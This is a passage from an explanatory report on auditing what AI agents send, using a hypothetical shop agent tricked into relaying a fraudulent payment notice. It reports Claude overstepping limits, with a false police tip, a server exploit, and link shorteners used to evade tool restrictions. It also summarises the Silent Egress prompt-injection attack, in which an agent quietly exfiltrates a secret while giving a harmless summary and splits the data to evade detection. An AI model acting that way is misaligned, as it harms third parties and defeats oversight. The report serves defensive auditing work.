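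Organisations can set stricter limits themselves, but they may exempt the accounts that agents are most likely to use. In May 2025, UW–Madison limited paid staff to 2,000 recipients a day and students to 500, according to its *Microsoft 365* page, but it left service accounts, which belong to software instead of people, at 10,000. The higher limit makes sense for software that sends the same approved notice to everyone. An agent that reads strangers' mail and writes its own messages arguably needs a lower limit than staff.

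A strict limit also gives an attacker a way to disrupt the shop. A Gmail user who exceeds a sending limit can't send new mail for up to 24 hours. If the attacker gets the agent to use up its limit on worthless messages, customers with real questions have to wait for answers. Separate limits for replies and for messages the agent starts would reduce this risk.

The shop can avoid most of the conflict by sending bulk mail another way. An employee would approve the chair warning once, and ordinary software would send it to the customer list, while the agent kept its low limit. Microsoft recommends a separate service, Azure Communication Services, for bulk mail, and doesn't count those messages towards the organisation's cap. One reader commenting on the January announcement complained that spammers were using that service for phishing, so a separate route needs its own limits.

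## How should providers audit what their agents send?

Even with a rate limit, somebody has to spot the false payment notices. If the shop and its provider keep records and review them, they have a better chance than the customer of catching the fraud, because they can see what the agent read before it wrote the notices.

Anthropic searched its own records in 2026 and, in October, published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, which describes what Claude models did on real websites during tests and in the company's own work. No outside attacker steered these actions, so they aren't cases of relaying. But they are good evidence about auditing, because an unwanted message is about as hard to find in the records whatever caused it.

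Anthropic sorts the actions into four groups. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form it should not have, got around token or fee requirements for data, and used link shorteners to evade limits in its web-fetching tool. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic notified each agency and briefed the White House. It describes the real-world impact as minimal.

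### The false tip in Philadelphia

The sensitive form was a police tip form. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) recounts that Claude Haiku 4.5's job was "generating and performing example tasks on randomly selected webpages". On 18 July, it reached PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, where the public can send the Philadelphia police information about unsolved killings. Claude wrote that it might have information about a case and had seen someone matching the description near the street named on the page, though the page contained no description of the killer. It left the name and contact fields empty and submitted the form.

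The agent's instructions told it never to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but they didn't forbid submitting forms. A monitor that looked only for broken rules might have let the tip through. Anthropic attributes most of the actions in its report to "persistence", meaning that Claude works around an obstacle when it should stop, but it explains the tip as example content that Claude produced for the task without trying to mislead anyone. The police couldn't have known from the form that the tip was example content or that an agent had submitted it.

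Anthropic found the tip on 28 September, 72 days after Claude sent it. News reports say the company told the police on 7 October, while a note in Anthropic's report gives 8 October. Most of the delay came before anyone at Anthropic knew about the tip, and the last nine or ten days went to a technical review. The police called the delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable".

According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the police then found the tip in the website's records, marked as spam and so never forwarded to them. The department told Bot Mutiny's sources that it saw no sign of a breach of its systems, but it objected to an AI system presenting a made-up tip as if it came from someone who knew something about a murder.

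Anthropic responded by turning off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. It also built tools and tested them on the cases in the report, and Bot Mutiny reports that they blocked every one. As with the test in which the updated Atlas agent resisted the resignation letter, the builders already knew which actions they had to stop.

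### What Anthropic had to search

In the Ukrainian news report *Anthropic не може надійно контролювати своїх агентів на базі штучного інтелекту*, Сизов (2026) writes that a review of model activity that began in July found the October cases. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), an earlier report from the same period, indicates how large such a search can be.

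Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts (records of what a model did in each run) from hacking tests in which it thought Claude could have reached the internet. It found three cases of Claude gaining access to other organisations' systems. The agent it had used to save time on the search missed a set of transcripts that also involved internet access. Anthropic came across these in August while collecting transcripts to share with METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and found a fourth case among them, from January.

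The company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first filter for signs of internet access, such as public IP addresses, flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or 1.9%. Claude reviewed those. The search found the four known cases again and no others as severe.

Finding the four known cases again is a reasonable but small check on the search. A search that misses half of all such cases would still find all four about 6% of the time, and Anthropic knew what these four looked like when it designed the search. The result also doesn't cover milder incidents. Anthropic published the result on 9 September, 19 days before finding the false tip.

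An audit first needs a list of every route by which an agent can reach the outside world. The fourth case stayed hidden because its transcripts weren't among those Anthropic searched. An operator could make the same mistake by auditing the support mailbox and forgetting that the agent can also post on a marketplace. Even the people who ran Anthropic's hacking tests didn't have an accurate list, because a misconfiguration had connected Claude to the internet when the tests were supposed to run in a closed simulation.

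### A record of the payment notice

Suppose the furniture shop keeps a record of every outbound action. The record of the false notice might look like this, with invented details:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Time | 14 October, 10:42 |
| User's request | The owner, at 8:30: deal with the inbox |
| Sources read beforehand | The shop's order database (trusted); email no. 4417 from an outside address, asking about a late delivery and mentioning a bank account (untrusted) |
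| Tool | Send email |
| Credential | The support mailbox's key, by its reference number |
| Recipient | The customer with the unpaid order |
| Exact content | The full text, including the order number and the stranger's account number |
| Approval | None required |
| Outcome | Accepted by the customer's mail server; she complained on 16 October |

Most of this looks normal. The owner did ask the agent to deal with the inbox, the credential is valid, and the recipient is a real customer who owes money. The relay shows up in the list of sources. A stranger's email contained the account number that later appeared in the notice, and the shop's own settings contained a different one. Without that list, a reviewer could see that the account number was wrong but not how it got there, and might suspect an employee.

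A list of sources doesn't establish which of them caused the message. An agent that has worked through the inbox since 8:30 may have read fifty emails by 10:42, and working out which one acted as an instruction is an unsolved problem. But ordinary software can search all fifty for the account number. This method works for details that must be copied exactly, such as account numbers, links and phone numbers, but works poorly for claims the agent has reworded.

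The software around the model has to write the record, because the agent may have been fooled. The record should contain the text of each source as the agent saw it, not just a link, because the linked document can change, as Ash's "constitution" did. If the agent keeps a memory between tasks, the record also has to show where each memory came from. Otherwise, a stranger's email from last week will look like the agent's own knowledge. The credential should appear as a reference number, because attackers would want to steal a log full of working keys.

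When the shop rents its agent, the full record may be split among several companies. The provider has what the model read, the mail service has what was sent, and the shop has the customer's complaint. A shared identifier for each action would let someone combine these records after a fraud. Both the identifier and the record itself are proposals. Researchers have tested similar source tracking as a way to block actions (see the earlier results for CaMeL and others), but apparently not as a way for human reviewers to find relays.

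### What the agent's answer leaves out

*Silent Egress*, a February 2026 paper by four researchers at eBay, measured how much an operator would miss if it audited an agent by reading what the agent tells its user.

Many assistants automatically fetch a preview of any link a user mentions, including the page's title and its description for search engines. The researchers put instructions into these parts of a page. When a user asked the agent to summarise the page, the agent read the planted text and sent a secret from its working context to the researchers' server in a web request. It then gave the user a summary.

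This happened in 423 of 480 runs, or 88%. In 95% of the successful attacks, the user saw a harmless answer, so checking the text of the answers would have caught few of them. The agent never contacted the server in 120 further runs with ordinary pages, so an unexpected request to an unknown server was a strong warning sign.

The success rate is weak evidence about current agents because the team used one small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, placed the secret directly in its context and gave it almost no security instructions. But any agent with tools can do one thing and report another, so the gap between answer and action doesn't depend on model size in the same way. Although the attack steals a secret, the lesson also applies to relaying messages. After sending the false notice, the shop's agent could truthfully tell the owner that it had answered the late-delivery question, so an auditor would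 have to check the mail log to find out what else it sent.

The researchers also had the agent split the secret into four pieces and send each in its own request. Splitting made the attack less reliable but harder to spot. Something leaked in 185 of the 240 split attacks, compared with 238 of the 240 ordinary ones. A check on the first request alone would have found sensitive data in 96.7% of ordinary runs but only 26.3% of split ones, so an auditor should look at everything an agent sent during a task together. The exact numbers need some caution, because the paper gives an even lower figure, 15.8%, for a check on the first three requests, which is impossible by its own definition since the first three include the first.

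The team tried several defences, with 30 runs each:

| Defence | Runs in which data got out |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| Marking the page's text as untrusted | 100% |
| Instructions never to obey web pages | 66.7% |
| Both of these | 56.7% |
| Allowing requests only to listed websites | 0% |

The zero follows from the design, because the attacker's server wasn't on the list. An attacker could still try to send the data through a listed website that forwards visitors elsewhere. Claude used link shorteners without any attacker suggesting it, which shows that the address in a request may not be where the data ends up. An audit record should therefore include the final destination too.

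Filters that looked for passwords or random-looking text in the requests also let nothing through. Oddly, the agent attempted far fewer requests when such a filter was on, although the filter acted only after the agent had made its choice. The paper suggests that the model avoided suspicious text because of the monitoring, but doesn't explain how the model could have known about it.

### How many messages does someone have to read?

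The simplest audit is to read a random sample of messages. If one message in 10,000 is bad, a sample of *n* messages contains at least one bad message with probability 1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^*n*, the same formula as for repeated attacks. An auditor therefore needs to read about 30,000 messages for a 95% chance of seeing a bad one. If the shop's agent sends 200 emails a day, that is every email for five months. An auditor who overlooks half of the bad messages would need to read twice as many.

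Random sampling is unlikely to catch a single targeted fraud. If a shop reads a random tenth of the mail its agent sends, it has a one in ten chance of reading a false payment notice. Random samples are better for estimating how often an agent makes ordinary mistakes and for checking what an automatic detector misses.

Now suppose the auditor has a very good detector, which catches 99% of bad messages and wrongly flags only 0.1% of good ones. In a million messages, 100 are bad and 999,900 are good. The detector produces

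- 100 × 0.99 = 99 true alerts, and
- 999,900 × 0.001 ≈ 1,000 false ones.

A reviewer would find about one bad message in every 11 alerts (9%), compared with one in every 10,000 messages read at random. Reviewing all the alerts would take about 37 hours at two minutes each.

The shop, which sends 200 emails a day, would get one false alarm every five days, which the owner can easily check. But a provider whose agents send 100 million messages a day would get about 100,000 false alarms daily. It would need software to check most of them, as Anthropic did by having Claude review the 9.2 million transcripts from the first stage. If Claude had wrongly flagged even 0.1% of those, people would still have had about 9,200 to read.

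The assumption that the detector catches 99% is the weak point. A filter that stops nearly all familiar attacks may catch none of an unfamiliar kind, as happened with the 108 forged-sender attacks on GPT-5.2. A model that reviews messages has to read text written by attackers, so it could be fooled too. It should have no tools, and other checks should also be able to raise an alarm.

### Before sending, afterwards, and from outside

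Only a check before sending can stop a harmful message from reaching its recipient. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, from the end of August, describes a similar check for the company's own tests. A classifier monitors for a model that aggressively probes its test environment, tries to escape it or unexpectedly gets internet access. When the classifier flags such behavior, it blocks the action before the tool runs, ends the task and alerts a person.

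As described, this classifier would probably not have stopped the Philadelphia tip even if it had been running in July. Claude was supposed to browse real websites in that test, and filling in a form is an ordinary part of browsing. A cruder check, such as holding every form submission for approval during tests, would have worked better.

Reviewing messages after the agent sends them can reveal patterns that no single message shows. Reviewers can also use information that didn't exist at the time. Once the shop learns that an account is fraudulent, it can search every past email for that account. The search takes seconds if the log contains the exact content, but may be impossible if it contains only summaries.

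Recipients notice problems that neither check was designed to catch. Rob Pike objected to the thank-you email he received, and participants in *Agents of Chaos* asked about Ash's mass email within minutes. Complaints are most reliable when many people get the message. Suppose each customer who receives the false notice has a 5% chance of writing to the shop about it. If 80 customers receive it, the most the shop's rate limit allows in six hours, the chance of at least one complaint is 1 − 0.95^80, or about 98%, compared with 5% if only one customer receives it.

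People can complain only if they know where to write. The Philadelphia police had no reason to connect the tip with Anthropic, so they could not have complained to it. Many organisations take complaints at an address beginning with "abuse@". An operator of agents could publish one too, state in each message that an agent wrote it, and have a person read the complaints. The agent's provider also needs a contact address, because a website owner like the host of DseWiki may be able to identify the provider but not the customer or team that ran the agent. Whoever receives a report should be able to find the message from its time and text, without asking the outsider to prove which agent sent it.

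The evidence for these measures is uneven:

| Measure | Has anyone tested it? |
|---|---|
| Allowing web requests only to listed websites | Yes. No attack got through in 30 runs of *Silent Egress*, with one small model |
| Blocking a flagged action before it runs | Partly. Anthropic's new tools blocked the cases they were built for, according to Bot Mutiny |
| Scanning past transcripts in two stages | Partly. Anthropic found four known incidents again, but the share it missed is unknown |
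| Searching sent messages for details copied from untrusted sources | Not as an audit |
| Reading a random sample | No. The figures above are arithmetic |
| A complaints address | Long in use for email, but apparently not measured for agents |

### What products and rules provide now

Businesses can already buy part of the audit record. Microsoft's audit log for Copilot, its workplace assistant, lists the files and other resources that Copilot opened to answer a request, and can mark a resource in which Microsoft's filters detected an injection. That is close to the field that exposes the furniture shop's relay. The log omits the text of the request and the answer, so an investigator has to retrieve it from another Microsoft service and match it to the log entry.

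Such a log also has to be complete. In 2025, the security researcher Zack Korman found that Copilot's log left out a file if the user asked Copilot to summarize the file without linking to it. Microsoft fixed the problem but, according to Korman, decided not to tell its customers that their logs might have gaps.

OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes security advice for programmers, issued a Top 10 for Agentic Applications in December 2025. The first entry is hijacking an agent's goals, which includes indirect prompt injection, and others cover misuse of tools and of an agent's identity. The recommended countermeasures include logging and monitoring. The list is voluntary, and it doesn't prescribe a standard log format that would let one company's investigators read another company's records.

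In February 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a concept paper on how organisations should identify and authorise software agents. NIST asked for public comment on how to log what agents do and how to track where the data in their prompts came from. Those are the right questions for relaying, but the paper only starts a project and imposes no requirements.

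The EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Both the provider and the organisation using the system must keep any logs they control for at least six months. The EU has postponed these duties from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for systems used in areas such as hiring, credit and policing, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products like machinery.

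A support agent for a furniture shop would probably not count as high-risk, so the logging duties wouldn't cover it even then. For most systems, the Act also doesn't specify what the log must contain. A company could record every email's time and recipient but not what the agent had read, and the false payment notice would look like any other email in the log.

### Who may read the records, and for how long?

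A complete audit log is also a copy of the shop's correspondence, including customers' addresses, orders and complaints, and sometimes details they expected only a support worker to read. Anyone who stole the log would have all of this in one place. European data protection law requires a company to collect no more personal data than it needs and to delete it once it is no longer needed, so keeping everything in case of fraud isn't a sufficient policy.

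The Philadelphia case gives a rough idea of how long providers should keep records. Anthropic found the tip on day 72, when a company that deleted its records after 30 days would have had none left. Keeping them for six months would have been enough in that case, but the fourth hacking incident, from January, came to light in August, when records kept for only six months might already have been deleted. RubyGems had a similar problem when it could check only recent access logs for stolen keys.

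One compromise is to keep different parts of each record for different periods. The shop could delete the full text after six months and keep the time, the recipient and a digest of the message for two years. If a customer later produced a suspicious email, the shop could compute its digest and confirm that the agent had sent exactly that text. But it could no longer search old messages for a fraudulent account number unless it had also kept a list of the account numbers and links that the agent sent. Nobody seems to have tested how long each part should be kept.

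Who can read the records matters as much as how long the provider keeps them. The people responsible for the agent's performance have a reason to overlook its mistakes, so someone else should be able to read the records. The system should log who reads them. The agent should have no access, because it could leak the records or be fooled again by an old attack stored in them. Most reviewers don't need to see whole conversations, so they could start with the alert and the few lines around it, and open the rest only if they have a reason.

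Outsiders can find what a company's own staff miss. Anthropic discovered its overlooked transcripts because it was preparing to show some to METR. Conrad Stosz of Transluce, an AI oversight lab, welcomed the company's October disclosure but said it "underscores the need for independent, credible, third-party verification", according to Bot Mutiny. An outside auditor would have to see customers' messages too, so the provider would need either its customers' permission or a way to remove personal details without removing the evidence.

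### When must the people affected be told?

Laws on data breaches set the best-known deadlines. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, an organisation must tell the regulator about a personal data breach within 72 hours of becoming aware of it, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. If the risk is high, the organisation must also tell the people affected without undue delay.

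These rules may not cover a relayed message. The false payment notice contained the customer's order number, but the agent sent it only to her, so the shop could argue that nobody saw data they weren't entitled to see. She could lose money, but a law about leaked data may not require anyone to warn her. The AI Act's duty to report serious incidents covers high-risk systems, and the reports go to the authorities. Contract or consumer law might still require the shop to warn her, and if she paid after the shop knew the notice was false, its silence is unlikely to help it in court.

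How soon a provider should warn a recipient depends on what the recipient might do with the message. Anthropic says it told the Philadelphia police as soon as its technical review was complete, nine or ten days after it found the tip. The tip had been in a spam folder since July, so the delay probably made little difference, though nobody at Anthropic could be sure of that before asking the police. But a customer who receives a false payment notice may pay the same afternoon. The shop should warn her as soon as it knows the account number is wrong, and find out later how the number got into the email.

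The customer may distrust a warning from the same address that just sent her a fraudulent message, so the shop could phone her or post a notice on its website that she can check herself. The warning should quote the false message, say when it was sent, and tell her to contact her bank if she has paid. The shop should also warn everyone else who received the same account number. It can identify them only if the log contains the exact text of the messages.

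Anthropic notified the affected government agencies privately and left their names out of its report, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. That seems reasonable while a flaw remains unfixed. But if a provider only notifies people privately, other website owners have no reason to check their own records. RubyGems users learned of a possible connection to OpenAI's agents from outside researchers, four months after the flood. A public report with the dates, the type of action and the kind of website would let others search for the same thing without identifying anybody.
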